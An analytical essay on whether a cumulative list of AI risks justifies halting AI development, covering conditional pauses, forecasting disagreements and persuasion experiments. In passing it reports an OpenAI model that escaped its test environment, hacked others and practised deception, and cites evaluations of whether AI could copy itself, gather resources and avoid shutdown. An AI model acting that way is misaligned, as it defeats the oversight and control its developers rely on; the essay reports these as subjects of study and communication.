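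In practice he favoured responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits in advance to pause if its models become dangerous before it has adequate safeguards. People who disagree about how close the danger is can still agree on what should happen if it arrives. He also said such policies were not enough without regulation. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her, and one commenter wondered whether this had influenced him.

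The running example shows why a conditional halt is attractive. Suppose a government has adopted remedies for all four risks and thinks they are equally likely to work well or badly. Adding a halt gains 1.3 points if they work badly and loses 2.2 if they work well, so halting regardless would lose about 0.4 points on average. Halting only if the remedies work badly would gain about 0.65 on average. The government would need a test to tell which is the case, but the conditional halt would be worthwhile even if the test were right only about 63% of the time.

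Misuse seems the easiest of the four risks to test for, since evaluators can measure whether a model helps amateurs plan an attack. It is harder to imagine a test that would trigger a pause when people were losing influence over the state, and by the time anyone was sure of the result, the state might no longer respond to the public. A conditional pause is therefore likely to protect best against misuse, which already has the best remedies.

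Competition can also lead a company to abandon a promise to pause. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is a serious problem for a conditional pause that depends on one company. *Pause For Thought* describes a strategy in which the leading developer stops just before its systems become dangerous and waits slightly less time than its rivals need to catch up. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new agency and ends by itself, but he thinks the current leader is only a few months ahead.

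Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed a coordinated slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). According to the news agency ANI, he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that. Evaluators could provide the test that a conditional pause needs, but they can slow development only if someone acts on their findings.

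Slowing down might be worthwhile where a halt is not. Suppose a slowdown reduced each remaining risk by a quarter instead of a half. With good remedies in place, it would save 1.9 points. It would be worthwhile if its downsides were 1.5 points, a quarter of the halt's, but not if they were 2 points, a third of the halt's.

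## Why does a list of risks convince some careful reasoners and not others?

A list of AI risks may not convince careful readers who doubt a premise that every risk on it depends on, usually that AI will soon become much more capable and that institutions will fail to adapt. Readers also differ in how much they trust calculations about such a future, and in whether they think disaster or safety would require an unlikely series of events.

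### One doubt that discounts every risk

Suppose all four risks in the running example now depend on this shared premise instead of on a race between developers. Each risk still has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe if the premise is true, and none if it is false. Ana thinks AI has a two-thirds chance of soon becoming very capable, and that institutions then have a three-quarters chance of failing to adapt, so she gives the premise a 50% chance. Ben puts those chances at one-quarter and one-fifth, so he gives it 5%.

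| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the shared premise is true | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of each catastrophe | 5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of at least one catastrophe | 17.2% | 1.7% |
| Points saved by a halt that halves each risk | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Points saved minus cost of 6 | +1.9 | −5.2 |

Ana and Ben agree about every risk on the list, given the premise. Ana could explain in detail how a coup might work without changing Ben's mind, because he already accepts that a coup would be a real danger in the world she describes.

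A longer list wouldn't convince Ben either. With 20 such risks instead of four, Ana's total would rise to 44%, but Ben's only to 4.4%. His total could never exceed 5%, however many risks she added, so a halt could never reduce his risk by enough to make up for the 6 points it loses. Ana would do better to look for evidence about the premise. If Ben thought the premise was more than about 38% likely, the original four risks would be enough to make the halt worthwhile.

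Ben can accept some harms without expecting AI to improve much. For example, fraudsters can clone voices with existing models. But a halt would leave existing systems in use, so it would do least to prevent these harms. Adding them to the list makes it more believable without making the case for a halt much stronger.

### One model or several

Ben might reject the halt even if he found nothing wrong with Ana's numbers. Holden Karnofsky's GiveWell essay *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* distinguishes two ways of making a decision. A sequence thinker builds one model, makes a best guess about each question in it, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. A cluster thinker considers what several perspectives recommend and gives less weight to the uncertain ones.

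Karnofsky gives the example of choosing between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research might help people settle space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each charity saves per dollar, then cuts the space charity's figure by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn to account for different doubts. Only 1/8,000 of the original estimate remains, but the space charity still wins because so many future lives are at stake. A cluster thinker also counts this result in the space charity's favour, but gives it little weight because it is so uncertain. She chooses the vaccine charity because it seems better run, experts favour it, and charities like it have a better record.

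The running example is sequence thinking, since it converts everything into percentage points and accepts the result. A cluster thinker might also consider how earlier predictions of technological disaster turned out, how well international bans have worked, and what most experts recommend. If these counted against a halt, a calculation built on guesses would not outweigh them. Karnofsky describes telling people that he sees no problem with their reasoning but is "not placing much weight on it anyway". To change his mind, they generally have to make the argument less uncertain, not just show that it has no obvious flaw.

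When one person estimates four risks with the same model, the estimates represent only one perspective. A cluster thinker would be more impressed if insurers, historians of technology and military planners independently came to favour halting. She might then support a halt without putting a number on the danger.

Karnofsky's first argument for cluster thinking is that one bad estimate can ruin a sequence. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's reasoning about cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them). Hanson gave each of ten propositions a probability of 50% to 80% and concluded that signing up was worthwhile. If even one of them deserved a probability of 1 in 100,000, or if he had overlooked an unlikely condition, the calculation would be worthless. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models and don't let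 any one dominate.

Limiting the weight of uncertain arguments could, however, lead someone to underreact to a danger that really is enormous. Karnofsky admits that, under this approach, the judgment that "Charity A seems like the better organization" may count as much as the claim that the other charity's goal is 200 billion times as important.

Cluster thinkers also often ask for stronger support for stranger conclusions, and it isn't obvious which conclusion about AI is the strange one. Stopping a whole field of technology would be very unusual, but so would building machines that outperform people at nearly everything.

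Karnofsky doesn't think either sequence thinking or cluster thinking is ideal, and he prefers sequence thinking for discussion and for finding new ideas. Someone who prefers cluster thinking can still support a halt, since Karnofsky's own ideal was a global pause.

### Weak arguments are easy to find

Karnofsky relates cluster thinking to an idea of his former colleague Jonah Sinick, who contrasted many weak arguments with one relatively strong one. The detective's three clues against John show why weak arguments can be enough together, and many questions have no decisive argument.

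The obvious objection is that people can find weak arguments for any side. Suppose there are ten weak arguments for a halt and ten against it, and each doubles the odds for its side. A person who heard all 20 would end with the same odds she started with. But if she started with even odds and her friends told her eight of the arguments for a halt and only two against, she would end at 64 to 1 in favour. She could have weighed each argument correctly and still be badly wrong, because she didn't allow for her friends telling her more of the arguments for one side.

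A strong argument is harder to produce on demand than a weak one, so comparing only the best argument on each side gives some protection against friends who argue only one side, though it ignores real evidence. Weak arguments are also rarely independent. Ten articles about AI and unemployment may all rely on the same survey, and a flaw in that survey would weaken all ten.

*Arguments in parallel vs arguments in series*, a post on LessWrong, defends long lists up to a point. If several arguments support a conclusion separately, the bad ones don't weaken the good ones, so a critic can't refute the conclusion by refuting the weakest argument. A commenter replied that this rewards people for producing enormous lists, and said they had seen lists of 100 arguments against evolution, which nobody has time to answer in full.

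Another commenter suggested checking the first two arguments and, if both are terrible, concluding that the list's writer can't tell good arguments from bad. That is a sensible way to save time, but the writer's poor judgement doesn't show that the list's conclusion is false. A third commenter pointed out that a reader who always stopped there would miss any good argument further down.

An economist reading a list of AI risks might check the entry on jobs, find it careless, and trust the entry on biological weapons less because the same person wrote both. A biologist might check the entry on weapons first, find it careful, and trust the whole list more. Neither is being unreasonable, although they reach opposite conclusions about the same list.

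### Splitting a claim into steps

The way someone divides a claim can also make it look more or less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, named one such error the multiple-stage fallacy. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) summarizes his main example, a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of about 2%.

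Yudkowsky objected that each probability should be conditional on Trump having passed the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. If the six chances were 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, his chance of winning the nomination would be 14%. Trump did win, but that doesn't show the 2% estimate was wrong, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

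The blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's full diagnosis, which includes two more errors. People overlook other routes to the same result, so they treat some stages as necessary when they aren't. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look improbable.

Yudkowsky had called jefftk's estimate of whether cryonics would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. jefftk replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that he knew of no other route to success likely enough to matter. He accepted that it is hard to imagine early successes vividly enough to revise the later estimates, but he still recommended listing the steps because it helps people avoid overoptimistic plans. Businesses use a similar method to estimate how many website visitors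 will eventually buy something, and he thinks this works much better than guessing the final figure directly.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, so the errors come from the numbers people put in. Someone who sees a claim split into ten steps should ask whether each step is necessary and whether the later estimates assume the earlier steps happened.

### Splitting a claim into routes

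*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, an EA Forum post by TFD, describes the opposite error. Someone who lists many ways an event could happen, and slightly overestimates the probability of each, will greatly overestimate the probability of the event. TFD notes that people seldom write these estimates down. They just call the case disjunctive, which leaves the exaggeration implicit. A list is misleading in this way only if the person who made it has overestimated the individual probabilities.

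Reluctance to use extreme probabilities can make a cautious forecaster underestimate some risks and overestimate others. Suppose a disaster requires ten steps, each 95% likely given the earlier ones. The disaster is about 60% likely, but a forecaster who never goes above 80% for any step will say about 11%. Suppose another disaster could happen by any of ten independent routes, each with a 1% chance. It is about 10% likely, but a forecaster who never goes below 5% for any route will say about 40%.

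A reader who suspects that a list of AI risks exaggerates the danger in this way can estimate the total before looking at the entries. If she estimates 5% and the entries add up to 20%, she has to revise one of the two. She might have forgotten some real dangers, or the entries might be too high, and she can only find out which by examining the entries.

### Four ways to survive

A list can also support safety. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne ask what would have to be true for humanity to survive AI, and they describe four "survival stories":

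- **Technical plateau.** Scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** People stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, for example by banning the research.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful systems exist but don't have goals that would lead them to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight.** People can reliably detect and disable systems that do have such goals.

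Humanity survives if any one of these stories is true, so disaster requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of disaster is about 6%. For the chance of disaster to reach 50%, each story would need about an 84% chance of failing. Soares's argument has the reverse structure, because humanity must clear every hurdle to survive. A halt would be a form of cultural plateau, which is one of the four stories, so under this framework its supporters are trying to make that story come true.

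Dung's published reply, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, praises the method but argues that it can overestimate the danger because the list of survival stories may be incomplete. For example, humanity might survive even if many superhuman AI systems exist, none of them shares human goals, and people can no longer control some of them, because the other systems would stop any one that tried to take over. Cappelen and his colleagues treat this scenario as a kind of oversight, but Dung thinks someone estimating the chance of oversight could easily forget it. Adding a fifth story called "anything else" doesn't help, because nobody can judge how likely it is without knowing what it contains.

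Dung notes that lists of disasters have the opposite weakness, since they may leave out routes to catastrophe and make the danger look too small. He therefore uses disaster stories to set a lower limit on the risk and survival stories to set an upper limit. If the lower limit were 30% and the upper limit 20%, at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong.

These limits hold only if the estimates for the listed stories are right. Someone who gives each disaster too high a probability, which is TFD's error, can set the lower limit above the true risk. A supporter of a halt may see the total for four risks as a minimum, since the list is surely incomplete, while an opponent sees the same total as inflated. Survival in this sense is also compatible with many of the harms in a cumulative case, such as mass unemployment.

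### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The best evidence on where careful people disagree comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and 11 people who were much more concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

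For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online. They also met in pairs by video, and moderators asked them to summarize each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table shows each group's median forecasts.

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
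| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Large fall in human well-being by 2100 because people misuse AI | 4% | 2% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The two groups barely converged. The concerned group's forecasts fell modestly, but not mainly because of the sceptics' arguments. Of the six members who lowered their forecasts, three cited the growing response from governments and the public. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarize the other's best arguments well.

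Both groups expected very capable AI this century, so Ben's doubt about capability can't explain most of their disagreement. They differed more over how soon AI would surpass people in everything that matters, how likely it was to develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond, which is the other half of the shared premise. Some sceptics also thought that many important tasks would still need humans once AI could do most cognitive work, and that AI would need much better robots before it could do the worst damage.

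Sceptics also tended to think many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants thought many things must go right for it to survive. One participant called these views "default-success" and "default-failure". Multiplying five 60% chances gives about 8%. The risk of extinction is therefore about 8% if extinction requires all five steps, and about 92% if survival does.

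Participants and researchers suggested about 250 events that could happen before 2030 and might change people's minds. The one expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median pair of opponents differed by 22.7 percentage points, and learning the answer would be expected to narrow that gap by only 1.2 points. If testers found these abilities, the median sceptic's risk estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

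That fits the groups' different views of evidence. Sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, whereas concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The two groups also trusted different people. If leading alignment researchers (who study how to make AI pursue the aims its makers intend) became much less worried, the concerned group would also worry considerably less, but the median sceptic wouldn't change their forecast.

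Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups isn't typical of the public. Most sceptics were generalists and the concerned participants were specialists, so it's hard to separate the effect of expertise from that of reasoning style. Nobody has shown that anyone can forecast events this far ahead, and the participants often said how speculative their numbers were.

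In a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study, Ryan Greenblatt suggested that its focus on extinction might be misleading. He thought extremely bad outcomes were perhaps five times as likely as extinction. This matters for a cumulative case, which mostly concerns harms that people would survive. The sceptics were slightly more worried than the concerned group about misuse that makes life much worse, so people might agree more on a list of such harms than on an argument about extinction.

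Even if the two groups agreed about the harms, they might not agree about a halt, because they expected the harms at different times. The concerned group put a 35% chance on at least one of the very bad outcomes happening before 2100, and only 4% on the following nine centuries. The sceptics put 7.6% before 2100 and about 32% after it. Someone who expects most of the danger after 2100 has little reason to support a ten-year halt now. But large differences in probability don't always matter for policy. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance.

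### What later surveys add

A later survey by the same institute asked experts how fast AI would progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), an EA Forum post, reports that experts on average gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI would compress years of research into days or weeks and outcompete any human software engineer. They gave 28% to a slow scenario, in which AI would remain a useful assistant, leaving about half for something in between.

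If Ben relied on that survey, and the shared premise required the rapid scenario by 2030, he could give the premise a probability of at most 23%, even if he were certain that institutions would fail. That is below the 38% he would need to support the halt. But institutions might also fail to cope with moderate progress, or with rapid progress a few years later, and either possibility would raise his estimate.

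The post's critic objects to presenting the survey's answers as probabilities because of how the question was framed. According to the post, a change of wording also changed people's estimates in an earlier survey on existential risk by the institute. Small differences between surveys may therefore reflect how the questions were worded as much as what the experts believe.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast and sorts their premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Ana and Ben could sort their own disagreement the same way. If Ben doubts that AI is improving quickly, new test results might persuade him. If he thinks institutions will adapt, he would learn more from how long hospitals take to fix flaws in their software. And if he thinks governments need more than a forecast to justify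 stopping people from building things, neither kind of evidence would be enough.

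## What do experiments show about arguing from many risks at once?

Experiments show that adding reasons to an argument sometimes makes it more convincing and sometimes less, depending on how good the extra reasons are and how carefully people read them. Most of these experiments concern products, health or student life. No published experiment seems to compare one AI risk with several in the same message. The studies measure only what people believe after reading an argument, so they don't show whether the argument is sound.

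### Listing the ways something could happen

People tend to think an event is more likely when someone lists the ways it could happen. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

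P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)],

where s is support. Listing the ways A could happen usually raises its support, perhaps because the list reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten.

Suppose a reader's support is 1 for "AI causes a catastrophe" and 9 for "it doesn't", so she puts the risk at 10%. She then reads that the catastrophe could come from misuse, power concentration, gradual disempowerment or social harms. If this doubles her support for a catastrophe to 2, her estimate rises to 18%. An opponent could then list ways to avoid a catastrophe. If that doubled her support for "it doesn't" to 18, her estimate would return to 10%.

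The actual danger is the same throughout this example, and the change in her estimate doesn't show whether the first list corrected an oversight or made her exaggerate the risk. Tversky and Koehler found that such distortions are greater when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. So it might help to ask her how many of 100 possible futures end in catastrophe.

### When a mild reason weakens a strong one

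A longer list can also be less impressive. Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012), in *The Presenter's Paradox*, found that people who put a package together tend to include anything favourable, while people who judge the package tend to average its parts. In an experiment with 54 people, those in the customer's role would pay an average of $242 for an iPod with a cover, but only $177 if it also came with a free song. Eleven of the 12 people in the seller's role chose to include the song.

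The same thing happened with punishments, which are more like a list of harms. Weaver and colleagues told some students that the penalty for littering was a $750 fine, and told others that it was the same fine plus two hours of community service. The 112 students rated the fine alone as more severe, at 5.8 on a seven-point scale against 5.2 for the combination, even though the combination is worse for the offender. Of 29 government employees, 25 recommended the combination. A leaflet that mentions higher electricity bills alongside engineered pandemics might similarly make AI seem less dangerous than one that mentions only the pandemics.

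Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *“Top 10” reasons*, tested whether this also happens with arguments. They showed 34 smokers either ten reasons to quit from an American government campaign or only the two strongest. On a seven-point scale, the average inclination to quit was 5.4 among those who saw two reasons and 3.9 among those who saw ten. Another 34 people had to choose a version for a campaign, and 88% chose the list of ten.

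Shorter lists were also more persuasive in two larger tests. Among 107 students, three reasons to vote produced a stronger intention to vote than ten did (6.3 against 5.5). Among 223 people online, a single reason to apply to the University of Michigan was slightly more convincing than ten (4.5 against 4.0). In a test with 54 people who wanted to be fit, a short list of reasons to exercise worked better only for those who enjoy thinking hard.

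These small studies measured what people said they would do, not whether they quit smoking, voted or exercised. They still show how adding a sound point to an argument can make it less persuasive. Better-smelling clothes are a real benefit of quitting, so mentioning them makes the case for quitting slightly stronger, even if it makes the leaflet less effective.

The effect may depend on whether people have anything to compare the list with. Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, report four studies in which people averaged when they judged one package alone but added when they compared two. Other researchers found that people who saw only one package were largely indifferent to the extra item, so mild additions may do less damage than the original experiments suggest. A voter who reads a single leaflet about AI might rate it lower because it includes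 a minor point, while a legislator comparing two leaflets would count the same point in its favour.

### More expert and more biased

How much people care about the subject also matters. Catapano's *15 reasons you should read this article!* describes an experiment, published in 1984 by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, in which undergraduates read three or nine arguments for a campus policy requiring an exam. Students who thought the exam was ten years away found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Students who expected it the next year read more carefully. They found nine strong arguments more persuasive than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments less persuasive than three weak ones.

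The weak arguments in that experiment were very weak. One, which Weaver and colleagues quote, compared requiring the exam only of graduate students to racial discrimination. The experiment is therefore better evidence about bad arguments than about modest but true ones, such as the minor reasons to quit smoking. It suggests that a long list of AI risks might impress people who think the subject doesn't affect them, while people who expect AI to take their jobs next year would examine each item.

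Catapano, Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala then ran three experiments with arguments that were all reasonable.

| People analysed | What they read | Effect of more arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 369 | Three or nine arguments for a brand of iced coffee | Slightly better opinion of the coffee, no more interest in trying it |
| 374 | One or ten positive reviews of a restaurant by the same person | No difference in opinion or interest |
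| 969 | Between one and ten such reviews | No difference in opinion or interest between one and ten |

In all three experiments, more arguments made the writer seem more expert, which helped, but also more biased, which hurt. The two effects largely cancelled out. In the third experiment, the writer seemed both more expert and more biased as soon as they posted a second review. Most participants expected a reviewer to post only one, and participants became suspicious at about three on average.

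Catapano thinks people would accept more arguments in an editorial than in restaurant reviews. If so, readers might find four AI risks in an essay normal but see forty as campaigning. Catapano also cites an older study in which people imagined being jurors. Hearing more arguments from either the prosecution or the defence moved them towards that side. Jurors expect lawyers to be one-sided, so a long list may have done little harm to the lawyers' credibility.

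### Do people average arguments?

In *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*, a LessWrong user relays a claim by someone called Ronny that people judge a position by the average quality of the arguments for it, not by their total quality or by the best one. Ronny finds this partly reasonable, because a bad argument is evidence that the speaker has poor judgement or will say anything to win. Ronny also argues that if concern about AI became a popular movement, more people would argue for it badly, and the average would fall even if the best arguments remained good.

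If people only averaged the strength of the reasons they were given, a cumulative case could never persuade them, because the average of several insufficient reasons is also insufficient. An overdetermined case, in which each reason is sufficient on its own, could still persuade them.

The experiments support only the claim that mild reasons sometimes reduce the effect of strong ones, not that people simply average them. Under pure averaging, nine strong arguments would be no better than three, but Petty and Cacioppo's careful readers found nine better. Averaging also predicts the wrong amounts. Participants in the smoking study rated the two strongest reasons 6.6 on average and the other eight 5.8, which gives about 6.0 for all ten, a fall of 0.7 points. Their ratings of how severe the consequences of smoking seemed actually fell by 1.6 points. For reasons for applying to Michigan, averaging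 predicts a fall of 2.1 points, but the actual fall was 0.5. These comparisons are rough because the researchers worded their questions about single reasons and whole lists differently.

The LessWrong user had noticed something similar when explaining why advanced AI might arrive soon. When the user gave a long list of reasons, people would focus on a dubious one and, if they stayed unconvinced by it, reject the rest. Giving only the two best reasons might have worked better. One commenter suggested instead that people focus on a weak point because it gives them more to talk about than a strong one they accept.

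Another commenter suggested that people do add arguments, but stop listening once the total seems implausible. The order of the list would then matter a lot, because a silly first item could keep readers from reaching a serious third one. Ronny also suggested a more cynical alternative to averaging, that people judge you by your best argument if they like you and by your worst otherwise.

### One AI argument at a time

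A single written argument about AI risk seems to change few minds. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (AI Impacts, 2024) describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated again. In the main poll, with 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

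One of the eleven arguments, included as a control, was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. An argument's popularity is therefore a poor guide to its quality, or even to whether it has changed anyone's mind.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as through catastrophic tools or the speed of change. Arguments about AI as a dangerous new agent ranked lower. This is mildly encouraging for a cumulative case, which leaves out takeover. An appeal to expert opinion did worst, perhaps because it gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates, well below the average respondent's own estimate of 24%.

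In the first poll, AI Impacts also listed counterarguments under each argument. Seven people raised their estimates, 21 lowered them, and 12 didn't change them. A commenter proposed adding a reply to each counterargument to see whether people were reacting to the counterarguments' content or just to their presence.

An event at Harvard in March 2026 came closer to that format. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after Soares gave a short talk on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Kestin then raised counterarguments, which Soares could answer. People estimated the risk by choosing one of seven ranges. Among the 89 who completed both surveys, the median rose by only one range, from 50% to 70%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 people didn't change their answers.

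Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the topic raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and there was no comparison group. People may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous.

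Neither study lists a funder. Soares had a stake in the Harvard result, since he is president of MIRI and co-wrote the book. Both studies were about extinction or something similarly severe, so they don't show how people respond to moderate risks.

### Jobs and children before extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared a wider range of risks. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each question showed four messages, and people picked those that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, so they saw each message about three times.

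Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst, although they came fourth of the six topics among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and those about inequality mainly to people aged 25 to 34. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health.

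This method ranks messages but doesn't measure how persuasive any of them is. Even the lowest-ranked theme might persuade many people, or even the highest-ranked only a few. Respondents saw several risks on the same screen, but in competing messages rather than combined in one. A parent who prefers the message about children to the one about weapons might find a message about both more alarming, or less believable, than either alone.

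People can also want action on a risk without wanting a halt. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about separate harms will lead to broad regulation, much as worries about air, wildlife and energy became a single environmental agenda. They warn that this anger might lead only to minor measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

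The researchers worked for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, and they don't say who paid for the test. They openly want to mobilize the public, and argue on psychological grounds that messages about extinction do this poorly. The test results fit that view, so a repeat by researchers who expected the opposite would be valuable.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reports that the researcher Emma Hoes tested whether messages about existential risk distract people from immediate harms, as is commonly claimed, and found that they don't. A campaign might therefore be able to mention both, although according to the same post, critics often focus on the weakest item on a list and ignore the rest.

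### From present problems to future ones

Focus groups run by Engagious in July and August 2026 heard many risks in one script. Engagious tests messages for businesses and issue campaigns, according to Climate One's *Rich Thau*, a profile of its president. In dial tests, participants register their reactions moment by moment as they listen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script that moves through four stages:

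1. Current problems, such as lost jobs, data centers, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem, an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked others and practised deception, in what Engagious calls the Hugging Face incident.
3. Future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, or AI itself threatens humans.
4. Government measures, such as safety tests, incident reports and a switch to turn systems off in a crisis.

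The second stage was new in August. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe seem plausible, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Engagious replaced the warnings with the Hugging Face story and reports a sizable effect on both groups. Together with the AI Impacts polls, this result suggests that appeals to authority are a weak way to argue about AI risk and that a real event may work better.

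Vividness could explain part of the effect. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a study in which stories about identifiable victims raised concern about AI more than statistical ones, apparently because readers found them more vivid. But Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. In the August version, for example, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing.

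The focus groups also can't show that several risks work better than one, because nobody heard a script with only one. Engagious didn't test the same risks in a different order or report the number of participants. It doesn't name a client, so readers can't tell whether a sponsor hoped for a particular answer.

None of the measures in the script was a halt. In July, participants supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, and some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did. These people wanted largely targeted remedies, and a longer list of dangers might not have made them want more.

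### The missing experiment

Other studies of messages about AI risk have not varied how many risks the messages cover. The experiment in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* gave 1,200 Americans either no article or one of three that differed in emotional tone.

A better test would randomly assign people to read about one of the four risks in the cumulative case, all four, or none. The messages should be equally long, because length alone may impress careless readers. Researchers should then ask whether people support a specific halt, with its downsides stated, not just whether they feel concerned.

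Suppose 40% of people who read nothing support the halt, and the four single-risk messages raise support by 8, 6, 4 and 2 percentage points. These invented figures show what the combined message would do under different theories:

| How people combine arguments | Rise in support from the combined message |
|---|---|
| They add them | 20 points |
| They judge by the best one | 8 points |
| They average them | 5 points |
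| They judge by the worst one | 2 points |

If readers add the arguments together, about 270 readers per group would probably be enough to show that the combined message beats the best single one. If they average the arguments, the combined message would do 3 points worse, and researchers would need about 4,300 readers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The smoking study, with 34 people in total, could reliably detect only a very large effect.

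Support could also rise by the full 20 points without anyone adding the risks together. If the 8%, 6%, 4% and 2% are different people, each convinced by one risk, a message covering all four risks could convince all of them. They would be a coalition like the 80 voters who favoured a halt for four different reasons. To check for this, researchers would have to ask each supporter whether any one of the risks would have been enough alone.

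They should also ask how capable readers expect AI to become, since someone like Ben, who doubts the premise behind every risk, may ignore a list of any length. They could test two versions of the combined message, one claiming that any of the four risks justifies a halt and the other conceding that only all four together do. The concession might make the writer seem less biased, or it might lead readers to dismiss the risks one by one. Afterwards, everyone could read an opponent's reply to the weakest item and answer the same questions again a month later.

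Another group could read a list that counts the same dictatorship twice, once as power concentration and once as gradual disempowerment. If that list persuaded people as well as a list of four distinct risks did, that would show that readers respond to the number of entries without noticing when two describe the same danger.
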